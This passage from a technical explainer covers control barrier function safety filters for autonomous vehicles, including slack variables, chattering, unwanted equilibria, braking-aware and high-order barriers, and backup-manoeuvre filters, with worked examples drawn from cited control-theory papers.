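Another option is to merge the barriers. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, replace h₁ to h_M with

−(1/β)·log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M))

This smooth function is never larger than the smallest of the h's, and is smaller by at most (log M)/β. With two margins in metres and β = 5, the difference is at most 14 cm. Merging leaves only one constraint, so the short formula for a single constraint applies again. However, Mestres and colleagues warn that merging can shrink the safe set and does not in general guarantee that the QP has a solution.

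### Does the output jump?

The invariance theorem requires a Lipschitz continuous controller. The one-constraint filter is Lipschitz if the network and the model functions are Lipschitz and L_g h stays away from zero. When the filter takes over, η is zero, so the correction starts from zero, whereas a shield would jump to full braking. The filter does not smooth the network's commands, so if u_nom jumps from one permitted value to another, the filter's output jumps too.

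With more constraints, continuity needs extra conditions. Mestres and colleagues assume that the QP always has a solution and that the active constraints are linearly independent, which roughly means that no two of them restrict the control input along the same line. A filter that controls only acceleration cannot satisfy this when two constraints are active, because both restrict the same single input. Its output may still be continuous, since the filter only clamps a number between two limits that change smoothly. In 2017 Ames and colleagues proved continuity for their cruise-control QP without force limits, but could not guarantee it once they added those limits.

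### Soft goals and hard constraints

The cruise controller that Ames and colleagues designed in 2014 had no network to correct. Its QP pursued a desired speed v_d directly, by means of a *control Lyapunov function* (CLF), which measures the distance from a goal and which some command can always reduce at a required rate. Theirs was V = (v − v_d)², with the constraint

V' ≤ −cV + δ

The *slack variable* δ, a second unknown in the QP, makes the speed goal a soft constraint, and the objective penalizes its square. The headway constraint has no slack, so when the two conflict, the QP relaxes the speed goal and the car keeps its distance.

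The 2017 version shows why the speed goal must be a soft constraint. The car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and its target speed is 22 m/s. With the paper's value c = 10, enforcing the speed goal strictly would require an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity. In the simulation, the car reached its target speed, then slowed to match the car in front, and never broke the headway rule. However, it exceeded the comfort limits of a quarter of g, both when accelerating and when braking, because the QP did not limit the wheel force.

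Ames and colleagues then added force limits and a barrier function that accounts for limited braking. With these changes, the car accelerated more slowly, braked earlier and met every constraint. Most of these runs used reciprocal barriers. When the researchers switched to zeroing barriers, the force varied more smoothly, which they attribute to how steep reciprocal barriers become near the edge of the safe set. The simulation used the same vehicle model as the controller, so it gives little evidence of how the controller would perform with an inaccurate model.

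### Slack on the safety constraint

A QP without a solution returns no command, and programmers are tempted to prevent this by giving the safety constraint a slack variable too:

L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) ≥ −δ, with δ ≥ 0

With the slack δ in the barrier constraint, the QP has a solution whenever the actuator limits leave some command available, but the proof of invariance no longer applies. A weaker guarantee holds for α(h) = γh. If δ never exceeds δ_max, a car that starts in the safe set keeps h above −δ_max/γ, though the QP itself does not enforce this limit on δ. For γ = 1 and slack of at most 0.5 m/s, the headway can fall up to half a metre short of the required distance.

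A squared penalty also weakens the filter when a strictly safe command exists. Suppose the objective in the running example is (u − 1)² + pδ². With p = 1, the filter commands −0.19 m/s² instead of −0.56, because a little slack adds less to the objective than a large correction. With p = 100, it commands −0.55, which is close to the strict command but still violates the safety constraint. A sufficiently steep penalty proportional to δ avoids this by making δ positive only when the strict problem has no solution. Engineers can log δ on the road to identify when the guarantee lapsed.

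Once δ returns to zero, a negative h climbs back towards zero, as it does after any other small violation.

### Chattering

Even a filter that keeps h positive can cause *chattering*, a rapid alternation between the network's command and the corrected one. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains that chattering arises when the controller steers towards the edge of the safe set, the filter pushes the vehicle back, and the controller steers towards the edge again because its objective has not changed. Chattering can also threaten safety, because the rapidly changing commands can excite motions that the vehicle model leaves out.

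Measurement noise has a similar effect. In the running example, an error of 0.1 m/s in the car's own speed shifts the acceleration limit by 0.16 m/s² when γ = 1 and by 0.56 m/s² when γ = 5. An aggressive decay rate thus makes the brakes respond to sensor noise. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue and structural resonance among the hazards for ground vehicles. In its tests, smoothing the measurements before they entered the barrier condition removed the command from that condition, and no run stayed safe. A larger safety buffer kept every run safe but did not stop the chattering. The paper's method builds the smoothing into the barrier so that the command still affects the condition.

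The third cause is the computer's finite time step. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines states where L_g h is close to zero. There the condition permits very large commands, and at L_g h = 0 it permits any command. In continuous time the vehicle passes through such a state in an instant, but a computer holds the command for a whole step. In the paper's simulation, with one-millisecond steps and a constant nominal command, the state left the safe set even though the filter was running. An elliptical barrier can have this problem, but the headway barrier avoids it because its L_g h is −1.8 everywhere.

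Brunke and colleagues propose three remedies, which they tested in simulation and on a quadrotor:

- Add a term to the cost that pulls the command towards a known safe controller as L_g h shrinks.
- Shift or rotate the safe set so that the troublesome states lie where the nominal controller is harmless.
- Replace a curved safe set with a flat-sided one for which L_g h never comes close to zero.

A shorter time step can also reduce chattering. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025), one filter stopped chattering when the step was small enough.

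Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead change what the optimisation minimises. An ordinary filter minimises only the present correction, so it may let the vehicle rush to the edge of the safe region and then correct it sharply. Theirs simulates the network on the vehicle model and minimises the sum of the next ten corrections, so it acts earlier. On a small drone, this reduced the oscillation near the edge from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. They used a predictive filter, which plans a safe path several steps ahead, but the idea does not require one. They advise against simply penalising fast changes in the command, since that also alters safe commands.

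### Standing still and going in circles

The filter changes only the present command and does not account for progress toward the goal. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) simulate an object whose controller drives it toward a point behind a wall. The object follows the controller until the barrier condition takes over, then slows down and settles at the permitted distance from the wall. Stopping is correct in this case because the object moves along a straight line and cannot go around the wall. A filtered vehicle moving in a plane may also stop, even though there is usually a way around.

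*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives a simple case. A vehicle that can move in any direction approaches its goal, the origin, from the north. A round obstacle of radius 1.5 m, centred 3 m north of the goal, stands in between. The vehicle's nominal velocity is (−6x₁, −x₂), where x₁ is its position east of the goal and x₂ its position north. This matches the goal function in the paper's simulation, which pulls six times as strongly sideways as forwards.

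At the northernmost point of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the nominal velocity is (0, −4.5) and points at the obstacle's centre. The filter corrects only at right angles to the surface, so it adds (0, +4.5). The sum is zero, so the vehicle stops. Such a point is an unwanted *equilibrium*, a state in which the system remains.

Whether the vehicle gets trapped at the equilibrium depends on how it moves when displaced slightly to one side. At a small distance ε to the east, the nominal command pulls the vehicle back at a speed of 6ε, while the curved surface deflects it outwards at 4.5ε/1.5 = 3ε. The pull is stronger, so the vehicle returns and the equilibrium is stable. If the sideways pull were only as strong as the forward one, the vehicle would be pulled back at ε and deflected outwards at 3ε, so it would go round the obstacle. Flatter obstacles deflect the vehicle less, which makes the rear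 of a parked lorry a worse trap than a pillar. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, even a vehicle that started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, analyse the general case, assuming a nominal controller that would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter. They prove that every unwanted equilibrium lies on the edge of the safe set. At a standstill h' = 0, and the active constraint requires h' = −α(h), so h must be zero. They also prove that the locations of these equilibria do not depend on α. Changing γ therefore cannot move the vehicle's stopping point, although changing the nominal controller or the cost weights can.

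For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, setting aside degenerate cases, there is always at least one unwanted equilibrium. At best it is a *saddle*, which traps only vehicles that approach along one exact line, and a slight disturbance frees them.

The vehicle may also keep moving without making progress toward its goal. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional system whose filtered state circles forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle, in a *limit cycle* that again no choice of α removes. In two dimensions, a linear α with a large enough γ rules out such cycles. They also show that for some systems with fewer commands than states, staying safe can force the state to grow without bound. In all these cases tests record no safety violations, so a test team has to measure progress separately. A standstill caused by the filter shows up as zero speed, h at zero and a persistent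 correction.

### Tuning the controller and the filter together

Reis and colleagues propose rotating the goal function during the drive so that it never pulls the vehicle straight toward the obstacle. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) locates all equilibria of the combined CLF and CBF program and proposes a modified QP. Chen and colleagues instead keep the ordinary filter and tune its parameters jointly with those of the nominal controller.

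The method covers linear systems, x' = Ax + Bu, with a linear nominal controller, u_nom = −Kx. It adjusts the gain K, the decay rate and the cost weights. In the experiments, each round simulates filtered drives from 512 starting points and scores them by their distance from the goal, both at the end and along the way. An optimisation step then improves the score. Without the filter, the nominal controller would provably still reach the goal after every update if it did so at the start.

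Chen and colleagues tested the method on a point that moves in a plane and chooses its own velocity:

| Safe region | Unwanted equilibria before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside of a disk | two, one of them stable | none observed |
| Outside of one round obstacle | one, stable | one, apparently unstable |
| A box with five elliptical obstacles | four, three of them stable | some remain, all unstable |

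After tuning, every simulated path stayed safe and reached the goal. For the single obstacle, this is the best possible result because a linear nominal controller cannot avoid the last equilibrium. The evidence that the traps disappear comes from these simulations, since the proof covers only the nominal controller. A car cannot move sideways at will, and a neural driving controller is far from linear, but Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and controllers to future work.

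## Choosing a barrier that brakes and steering can satisfy

Suppose the car in the running example travels at 20 m/s, 36 m behind a car doing only 5 m/s. The headway function h = D − 1.8v is exactly zero, so the car is on the edge of the safe set, where the barrier condition requires h' ≥ 0:

(5 − 20) − 1.8u ≥ 0, or u ≤ −8.3 m/s²

If a car can brake at no more than a quarter of g (2.45 m/s²), its margin shrinks by 10.6 m every second even at full braking. Changing the decay rate α does not help at this state, because α(0) = 0 for every α.

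When the barrier condition requires more braking than the car can produce, a QP that includes the braking limit has no solution. If the programmer leaves the limit out and clips the QP's answer afterwards, the program reports no error and the car leaves the safe set. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, simulated the clipped version of the 2014 cruise controller. It started to brake after 5.0 seconds, reached the limit at 5.9 seconds and then broke the headway rule. In a driving log, this failure appears as a command stuck at its limit while h falls faster than α(h) allows.

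The headway function is therefore a candidate CBF for this car, but not a valid one. On the edge of the safe set, full braking gives h' = v_L − v + 1.8a, where a is the hardest braking available. This is negative whenever the closing speed v − v_L exceeds 1.8a, or 4.4 m/s here. A car in steady traffic rarely closes that fast, so an invalid candidate can work for many hours until the car meets the end of a queue.

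Agrawal and Panagou give a simpler example. The system x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, has the safety requirement x ≤ 2. At x = 2, the state moves outwards at a speed of at least 1, whatever the command. The smaller set x ≤ 1 works because u = −1 holds the state still at x = 1. The remedy for the car is likewise to exclude the states from which its actuators cannot keep it safe. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) attributes the problem to timing, since the ordinary condition may become active too close to the edge of the safe set.

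### Building the braking distance into the barrier

For car following, an exact formula gives the states from which the rear car can still stay safe, assuming the front car holds its speed and the rear car brakes as hard as it can from now on.

1. After t seconds, the rear car's speed is v − at and the gap is D − (v − v_L)t + ½at².
2. The headway margin at that moment is h + (1.8a − (v − v_L))t + ½at².
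3. If the closing speed is at most 1.8a, the margin never drops below its present value h.
4. Otherwise it is lowest at t = (v − v_L)/a − 1.8, where it equals h − (v − v_L − 1.8a)²/(2a).

The lowest margin becomes the new barrier:

h_B = D − 1.8v − (v − v_L − 1.8a)²/(2a) if v − v_L > 1.8a

h_B = D − 1.8v otherwise

In the failing example, the last term is 22.8 m, so the car needs a gap of 58.8 m instead of 36 m. If it starts braking fully at that distance, it just reaches the headway limit after 4.3 seconds, when its speed is 9.4 m/s and the gap is 16.9 m. The margin grows after that.

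The filter can always satisfy this barrier. Differentiating the first line gives

h_B' = −(v − v_L)(1 + u/a)

which is zero under full braking. The condition h_B' ≥ −γh_B then becomes u ≤ −a + aγh_B/(v − v_L), and inside the new safe set the right-hand side is never below −a. The extra term also costs almost nothing in ordinary traffic. At 20 m/s behind a car doing 15, it adds 7 cm to the required gap.

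Ames, Xu and colleagues, in *Supplemental material for "Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs"*, derive the same formula as one case of a longer list that also covers a braking front car. They leave out air drag, which only helps the car to slow down, and assume that it reacts without delay. They also give a simpler, conservative barrier. For a front car at constant speed it is

h_C = D − 1.8v − (v − v_L)²/(2a)

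This version requires the headway for the *starting* speed throughout the manoeuvre. In the example, the car must still have a 36 m gap when it has slowed to 5 m/s, although the rule requires only 9 m at that speed. The next table applies the formulas to a car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at up to 0.25 g, behind a car initially moving at 5 m/s.

| Behaviour of the front car | Gap required by the exact barrier | Gap required by the conservative barrier |
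| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds its speed | 58.8 m | 81.9 m |
| Brakes at up to 0.25 g | 80.4 m | 112.5 m |
| Brakes at up to 1 g | 84.2 m | 116.3 m |

The assumption about the front car therefore matters about as much as the choice of formula. A designer who assumes the front car holds a constant speed accepts a gap of 58.8 m. If the front car then brakes at 0.25 g and the rear car keeps to its own limit of 0.25 g, they collide at about 9 m/s. Assuming that the front car brakes at 1 g instead of 0.25 g adds less than 4 m to the required gap, because a car at 5 m/s stops within a few metres at either rate.

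The conservative barrier's extra distance lets the car recover from a small violation. On the barrier's edge, in the constant-speed case, the filter requires only 1.9 m/s² of braking, and full braking raises h_C by 4.4 m every second. With γ = 1, the filter can therefore meet the condition even when h_C is as low as −4.4 m. The exact barrier has no such reserve while the car is closing fast. Just outside its safe set, full braking only stops h_B from falling further, and the QP has no solution, so the filter needs a separate rule, such as braking as hard as possible. In the 2017 simulations, however, the exact barrier gave the shorter following distance.

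A designer must also choose a, the braking deceleration that the barrier assumes, and it need not be the comfort limit. With emergency braking of 8 m/s², the required gap behind a car at a constant 5 m/s shrinks to 36.0 m, so the plain headway function is almost good enough. With 1 m/s² on ice, the gap grows to 123 m. If the estimate of a is too low, the car keeps a larger gap than it needs. If it is too high, the barrier can again require more braking than the car can deliver.

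### The same idea for steering

A car that drifts sideways also needs room to stop drifting. Let y be its distance from the lane centre, positive to the left, and y' its sideways speed. Ames and colleagues limit sideways acceleration to a_max = 0.3 g, or 2.94 m/s², and let the car's centre move up to y_max = 0.9 m from the lane centre. That figure comes from a lane 12 feet wide and a car 6 feet wide. At full opposite steering the drift ends after |y'|/a_max seconds, during which the car covers another y'²/(2a_max). What is left at that point is the barrier:

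h_F = (y_max − sgn(y')y) − y'²/(2a_max)

The sign function sgn(y') selects the lane edge the car is moving towards. A car that is 0.5 m left of centre and drifting left at 1 m/s has 0.40 m left and needs 0.17 m to stop drifting, so h_F is 0.23 m. At 2 m/s it needs 0.68 m, so although it is still between the lines, it cannot stay there without exceeding the acceleration limit. Full opposite steering gives h_F' = 0, just as full braking did for h_B.

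The value of h_F jumps when the drift changes direction, because the relevant lane edge changes. It can also be positive for a car that is far outside the right-hand line but moving left. Ames and colleagues therefore intersect the set with |y| ≤ y_max and prove separately that the car stays in the intersection. A designer can avoid the jump by using one function per lane edge and including the drift term in each only while the car moves towards that edge. The two functions never conflict, because only one restricts steering at a time.

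The limit a_max also covers only acceleration relative to the lane. At the simulated speed of 27.7 m/s, following a bend with a radius of 500 m takes 1.5 m/s², so the tyres may have to supply almost 4.5 m/s² in total. On a wet bend, the designer has to subtract the acceleration needed to follow the bend from what the tyres can supply before setting a_max. A real steering system also takes time to build up lateral acceleration, so the designer has to allow for that delay.

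The 2017 barrier assumes the car always points along the lane. In *Safety Filter for Lane-Keeping Control*, Jiang, Gan and colleagues (2024) account for the car's length and heading by requiring the corners of a box around it to stay within the lane. The states that meet this requirement form a region with sharp corners in the plane of heading and position. Since a CBF has to be differentiable, they approximate the region by a parallelogram and use the largest ellipse inside it, which covers 79% of the parallelogram's area. In simulation, every run that started in the ellipse stayed there.

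But Jiang and colleagues treat steering as unlimited. At one state on the edge of their ellipse, the rear axle is on the centre line and the car points 13.5° to the left. At their speed of 20 m/s, the filter commands 10° of steering to the right, which in their model produces a sideways acceleration of 26 m/s², or about 2.6 g. No ordinary tyre can provide that, so the function is a valid CBF for the geometric model but only a candidate for a real car at that speed. The 2017 formula excludes this state because the car is drifting sideways at 4.7 m/s and would need 3.7 m to stop drifting.

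### When the command does not appear in h'

Many natural safety rules depend only on position. For a stationary obstacle, let h be the distance remaining beyond a required clearance. Then h' = −v, which does not contain u. Acceleration affects distance only through speed, so u first appears in the second derivative, h'' = −u. The number of times h must be differentiated before u appears is its *relative degree*, which is two here. The headway function has relative degree one because it contains the speed.

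With relative degree two, L_g h is zero and the ordinary condition cannot tell commands apart. At each state it permits either all of them or none. In 2017 Ames and colleagues gave a construction for higher relative degrees that assumes unlimited commands, and they left limited ones as an open question. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, instead build a chain of conditions, called a *high-order control barrier function*. For relative degree two it reads:

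ψ₀ = h

ψ₁ = ψ₀' + α₁(ψ₀)

ψ₂ = ψ₁' + α₂(ψ₁)

The filter enforces ψ₂ ≥ 0, the only condition that contains the command. If ψ₂ ≥ 0 at all times and ψ₁ starts nonnegative, ψ₁ stays nonnegative by the same argument as for an ordinary barrier. Then h also stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. The guarantee therefore covers only cars that start with both h ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (Molnár, Orosz and Ames, 2023) uses the same two-step barrier to check existing cruise controllers. It needs to examine only the boundary where ψ₁ = 0, because on the boundary where h = 0, ψ₁ ≥ 0 already implies h' ≥ 0.

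With linear functions, α₁(r) = p₁r and α₂(r) = p₂r, the filter's condition becomes

h'' + (p₁ + p₂)h' + p₁p₂h ≥ 0

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s detects a stopped car 40 m beyond the clearance, and both rates are 0.5 per second. The condition becomes −u − 20 + 10 ≥ 0, which requires braking at 10 m/s² or more. If the car can brake at most at 6 m/s², the QP has no solution, even though the car could stop in 33 m, with almost 7 m to spare.

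This happens because ψ₁ ≥ 0 means v ≤ p₁h, so the permitted speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance. A car slowing along this limit must brake at p₁v, so it brakes hardest at the start, when it is fastest. With a braking limit a, the chain is valid only for speeds up to a/p₁. At 20 m/s with a limit of 6 m/s², p₁ can be at most 0.3, and ψ₁ ≥ 0 then requires a distance of at least v/p₁ = 67 m, twice the stopping distance. But the car in the example is 40 m away and satisfies ψ₁ ≥ 0 only if p₁ ≥ 0.5, so no constant p₁ meets both requirements.

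The same filter would have braked gently if the car had detected the obstacle earlier. With both rates at 0.5 and a network that holds 20 m/s, the filter starts to brake at 80 m and never needs more than 3.7 m/s². It has to brake harder when an obstacle suddenly appears at close range, such as a car cutting in.

Xiao and Belta propose reducing the rates until the condition no longer conflicts with the braking limit. In their simulation, a car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind one at 13.9 m/s, and may brake at up to 0.4 g. Rates of 1 were small enough with linear functions, while quadratic functions needed a factor of 0.02. They left the braking limit out of the QP and relied on this tuning, which works for the approach they tested. They note that the starting state must still satisfy every condition in the chain.

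A square-root function, α₁(r) = √(2ar), would turn ψ₁ ≥ 0 into the true stopping limit v ≤ √(2ah), but its slope is infinite at zero, and the theorem requires differentiable functions. For a simple car, putting the stopping distance v²/(2a) directly into h is easier and also reduces the relative degree to one.

### Letting the rates adapt

A fixed rate suits only one braking limit, and the limit changes with the road surface. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2022) makes the rate p₁ a variable that the QP adjusts while the car drives. The QP solves for both the acceleration and ν, the rate of change of p₁, and another barrier condition keeps p₁ nonnegative. This adds the term νh to the chain. In the example with 40 m left, the term equals 40ν, so increasing p₁ at 0.1 s⁻² allows an acceleration of −6 m/s² instead of −10 m/s².

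This *parameter-adaptive* barrier still implies h ≥ 0 as long as the condition holds, but a solvable QP is no longer evidence that the car can stop. Because ν has no upper limit, the QP can have a solution even when the car is 25 m from the obstacle and needs 33 m to stop. The rate p₁ must be at least v/h and grows without bound as the distance runs out. The feasibility theorem excludes this case by assuming that the condition becomes active while the original problem, with its real braking limit, still has a solution. Xiao and colleagues steer p₁ towards a small target value so that braking starts early enough, but the designer has to find that value. A rapid rise in p₁ in the log suggests that the target was too high.

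Xiao and colleagues' *relaxation-adaptive* barrier replaces h with h − r, where r is a nonnegative buffer that the QP can shrink when the brakes cannot slow the car fast enough. It adds fewer variables when the relative degree is high, but it is more conservative. For cruise control, they recommend a target for r of at least the minimum braking distance, so the designer still has to calculate that distance.

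### Shrinking the set step by step

Braking in a straight line has a neat formula, but most vehicle models do not. Agrawal and Panagou offer a general recipe, the *input-constrained control barrier function*. It starts from a candidate h and defines

b₁ = inf over u in U of [h' + α₀(h)]

b₂ = inf over u in U of [b₁' + α₁(b₁)]

and so on, up to some b_N. The infimum is the greatest lower bound, so b₁ ≥ 0 means that even the worst allowed command, here full acceleration, satisfies the barrier condition for h. The certified set consists of all states where h and every b are nonnegative. Inside it, only the last function restricts the command. The theorem states that if some allowed command always satisfies the barrier condition for b_N on this set, the car stays in the set within its actuator limits. For a function of relative degree two, the first infimum changes nothing, because h' does not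 contain u, and the recipe starts out like the high-order chain.

For the cruise-control example, with the same headway rule and 0.25 g limit, the construction stops at b₂ and uses α₀(r) = 4r, α₁(r) = 7√r and α₂(r) = 2r. An optimisation program checks validity by searching the certified set for the state where the best command gives the smallest value of the condition's left side. That minimum was 2.33, so b₂ passed. The resulting filter began to brake after 2.9 seconds instead of 5.0 and kept the headway throughout. It takes about as long to compute as an ordinary barrier filter because the search is done during design.

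The search is also the weak point. The problem is not convex, so ordinary software may return a state that is not the worst one, and the result holds only for the speeds searched. A hand calculation without drag shows that the same three functions fail once the closing speed exceeds about 12 m/s, so the designer would need new ones for the 15 m/s in the opening example. The recipe gives no method for choosing them, and Agrawal and Panagou describe their own choice as arbitrary.

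### One function instead of a chain

The number of functions to tune grows with the relative degree. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *TTCBF*, reduce it to one with a *truncated Taylor control barrier function*. They take the discrete-time condition, under which the margin may lose at most a fraction λ, and apply it over as many time steps as the relative degree. A Taylor series then predicts the future margin from the present derivatives. With relative degree two and a time step Δt, the look-ahead is T = 2Δt and the condition is

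T·h' + ½T²·h'' + λh + R ≥ 0

Here R is the most negative error that cutting off the series could cause. The condition keeps h nonnegative at the sampling instants if h is nonnegative for the first few steps and an allowed command can satisfy the condition at each step. Xu and Alrifaee estimate R from recent derivatives, so the proof depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

A barrier condition with fewer parameters can still require more braking than the vehicle can deliver. With Δt = 0.05 s, λ = 0.05 and R left out, the condition is equivalent to a high-order chain with rates of about 0.51 and 19.5 per second. When the vehicle approaches the stopped car at 20 m/s, this condition lets the network hold its speed at 40 m but requires 10 m/s² of braking at 39 m. Raising λ moves the intervention even closer to the obstacle.

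In an adaptive version, the QP sets λ between 0 and 1 at every step. Xu and Alrifaee compared it with the two adaptive barriers of Xiao and colleagues on a simulated robot in a circular corridor with 16 obstacles, and all three avoided collisions.

| Method | Design parameters | Mean distance from the centre line | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive truncated Taylor | 18 | 0.76 m | 0.71 ms |
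| Parameter-adaptive | 72 | 0.95 m | 1.56 ms |
| Relaxation-adaptive | 126 | 0.79 m | 0.78 ms |

The saving in design work is the clearest result. The differences in driving are small and come from one corridor, with tuning by the inventors of one of the methods. The adaptive λ makes a solution more likely but does not guarantee one.

### Roads without a formula

A lane of constant width has a simple barrier, but maps store real road edges as *polylines*, chains of short straight segments. The distance to a polyline has kinks where segments meet, and h needs smooth derivatives. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, replace this distance with a *pseudo-distance*. They assign a direction to each point of the polyline and let it turn gradually along each segment. They measure the pseudo-distance at right angles to this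 direction, so its gradient changes smoothly from one segment to the next.

Three equal circles cover the car, and each must keep clear of the left and right edges, which gives six barriers. The circles have to stick out at the sides. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the paper's formula gives a radius of 1.17 m, which adds 27 cm on either side. More circles fit the car more tightly but take longer to compute. Acceleration and steering rate first appear in the second derivative of each barrier, so the filter uses a truncated Taylor condition. *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2025) introduced this version of the condition, an earlier one that looks one time step ahead rather than two.

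The test used a deliberately undertrained network on four simulated maps, including a motorway interchange and an intersection with winding lanes. Without the filter, the network hit the road edge an average of 7 to 29 times per 30-second run. With the filter, it never hit the edge in 20 runs. One cycle took less than 25 ms on a laptop, fast enough for 40 corrections per second.

These runs are good evidence that the geometry works, but they hardly test the actuators. The simulated cars were 16 cm long and could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², about 4 g, and turn their wheels at 40 radians per second. The filter also treated the Taylor error as zero, and there was no other traffic. Xu, Che and Alrifaee warn that the QP can have no solution if the road narrows abruptly, especially under tight limits. Their method does not establish recursive feasibility, so a safe command at one step does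 not ensure that one exists at the next. *Backup-based* barriers address this by simulating a fixed fallback manoeuvre on board. This extends the braking calculation behind h_B to vehicles and roads for which there is no formula.

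## Using a backup manoeuvre so that a safe command always exists

A barrier condition limits how much of its margin a car may use up now, but does not guarantee that the car can still satisfy the condition a moment later. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, can brake at up to 6 m/s² and receives a new command every 0.1 s. Let h be the distance left before the required clearance, and let the discrete-time condition allow the car to use up a fifth of h per step (λ = 0.2). The car covers 2 m per step, so it may hold its speed until h is 10 m. One step later h is 8 m, and the car may cover only 1.6 m in the next step. Slowing to 16 m/s within 0.1 s would take 40 m/s² of braking. To stop in time, the car should have started braking when h was 33 m.

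Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, from 8.3 m at 10 m/s to 33 m at 20 m/s, while the margin at which the condition first requires braking only doubles, from 5 m to 10 m. With these numbers, the car can obey the condition only at speeds up to 3 m/s. A smaller λ helps, but it makes the car slow down much earlier than necessary, as low rates do in a high-order barrier.

The condition does not guarantee that a filter able to find a safe command now can find one at every later step, a property called *recursive feasibility*. One way to obtain it is to choose a fallback in advance, such as full braking in the lane, and accept only commands after which that fallback still works.

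### Simulating the fallback

In the method described in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021), the designer supplies a constraint set, a backup manoeuvre that respects the actuator limits, and a small terminal set in which the car can remain safely forever, such as all states in which it is stopped and clear of everything. At each step, the filter simulates the backup from the current state for T seconds. The *certified set* contains every state from which the simulated car stays within the constraints and ends in the terminal set. A car in the certified set can stay there indefinitely by carrying out the backup until it reaches the terminal set and then remaining in that set. A longer T makes the certified set larger.

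The barrier function is the smallest margin along the simulated path, including the margin inside the terminal set at the end. For a car that brakes at a towards a fixed obstacle, the simulation reproduces a familiar formula:

h − v²/(2a)

This is the distance left over after an emergency stop.

The filter must also determine how the present command would change the smallest margin. As it predicts the path, it computes how much each future state would shift if the present state shifted slightly. For each of a series of instants along the path, it then uses the chain rule to turn the predicted margin into a linear constraint on u, and imposes that constraint.

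The backup command satisfies all of these constraints. A car carrying out the backup follows the path the filter has already simulated, so the predicted margins stay the same, and the constraints only limit how fast those margins can shrink. The terminal constraint also holds if the designer picks a suitable α for it. The QP therefore has a solution at every state in the certified set. The method also handles relative degree, because braking now changes the predicted distance two seconds from now.

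For a car travelling at 20 m/s with 40 m left before the clearance, the two-step chain of Xiao and Belta, with both rates at 0.5, required braking at 10 m/s² and left the QP without a solution. The backup barrier is 40 m minus the 33.3 m stopping distance, or 6.7 m, and with γ = 1 it requires braking at only 4 m/s².

Using a backup manoeuvre requires more onboard computation. For a simple three-state car, Chen and colleagues needed 1.4 ms to simulate the backup and 3.6 ms to solve the QP, compared with about 0.5 ms for a filter with a precomputed barrier. A quadrotor model with 16 state variables took 33 ms, but none of the precomputed methods they compared could handle it. The size of the certified safe set depends on the backup. In a lane-keeping test, a gentle steering backup gave a set clearly smaller than the largest possible safe set. When they let the backup steer more aggressively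 and slow to a stop, the two sets became almost identical.

### When full braking is the wrong backup

A backup can itself be dangerous. If the left wheels are on ice and the right wheels on dry asphalt, full braking on both sides turns the car and may spin it, while equal braking on both sides lengthens the stop considerably. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, design a filter for this case that limits the car's rotation and sideways slip without forcing them to zero. They list three requirements for a valid backup:

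- The terminal set lies inside the constraint set.
- The backup never commands more than the actuators can deliver.
- The backup keeps the car in the terminal set once it is there.

According to Gacsi and colleagues, most earlier designers relied on physical intuition and did not always verify the third requirement. Gacsi's method starts from a steady operating point and a controller that makes the car behave like a simple linear system around it. Standard theory then gives an ellipse that the linear system cannot leave. The designer shrinks the ellipse until the brakes never reach their limit inside it, and clips the commands outside it. The proof still holds because it requires linear behaviour only inside the ellipse. Simulating the backup then enlarges this small set.

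Gacsi and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a four-wheel model. The filter needs an operating point at which the brakes can still apply more force, so the driver's steering must change slowly. Like Chen and colleagues, they impose the constraints only at a finite number of instants along the predicted path, so the filter can miss a violation between them.

### Other ways to preserve an escape

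Several other filters also keep a safe manoeuvre available. They differ in what they compute and in what they do when the network's command fails the check.

| Filter | Computation | Intervention | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup CBF | simulates the backup and its sensitivities | nearest command that meets every constraint | a QP with many constraints |
| Model predictive shielding | simulates the network for one step, then the backup | the backup command | abrupt changes |
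| Gatekeeper | simulates the network for up to several seconds, then the backup | the backup command | a forecast of the network's behaviour |
| Predictive safety filter | optimises a whole sequence of commands | the first command of the sequence | a hard optimisation at every step |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | looks up a value computed during design | the best command for safety, or the nearest safe one | design computation that grows exponentially |

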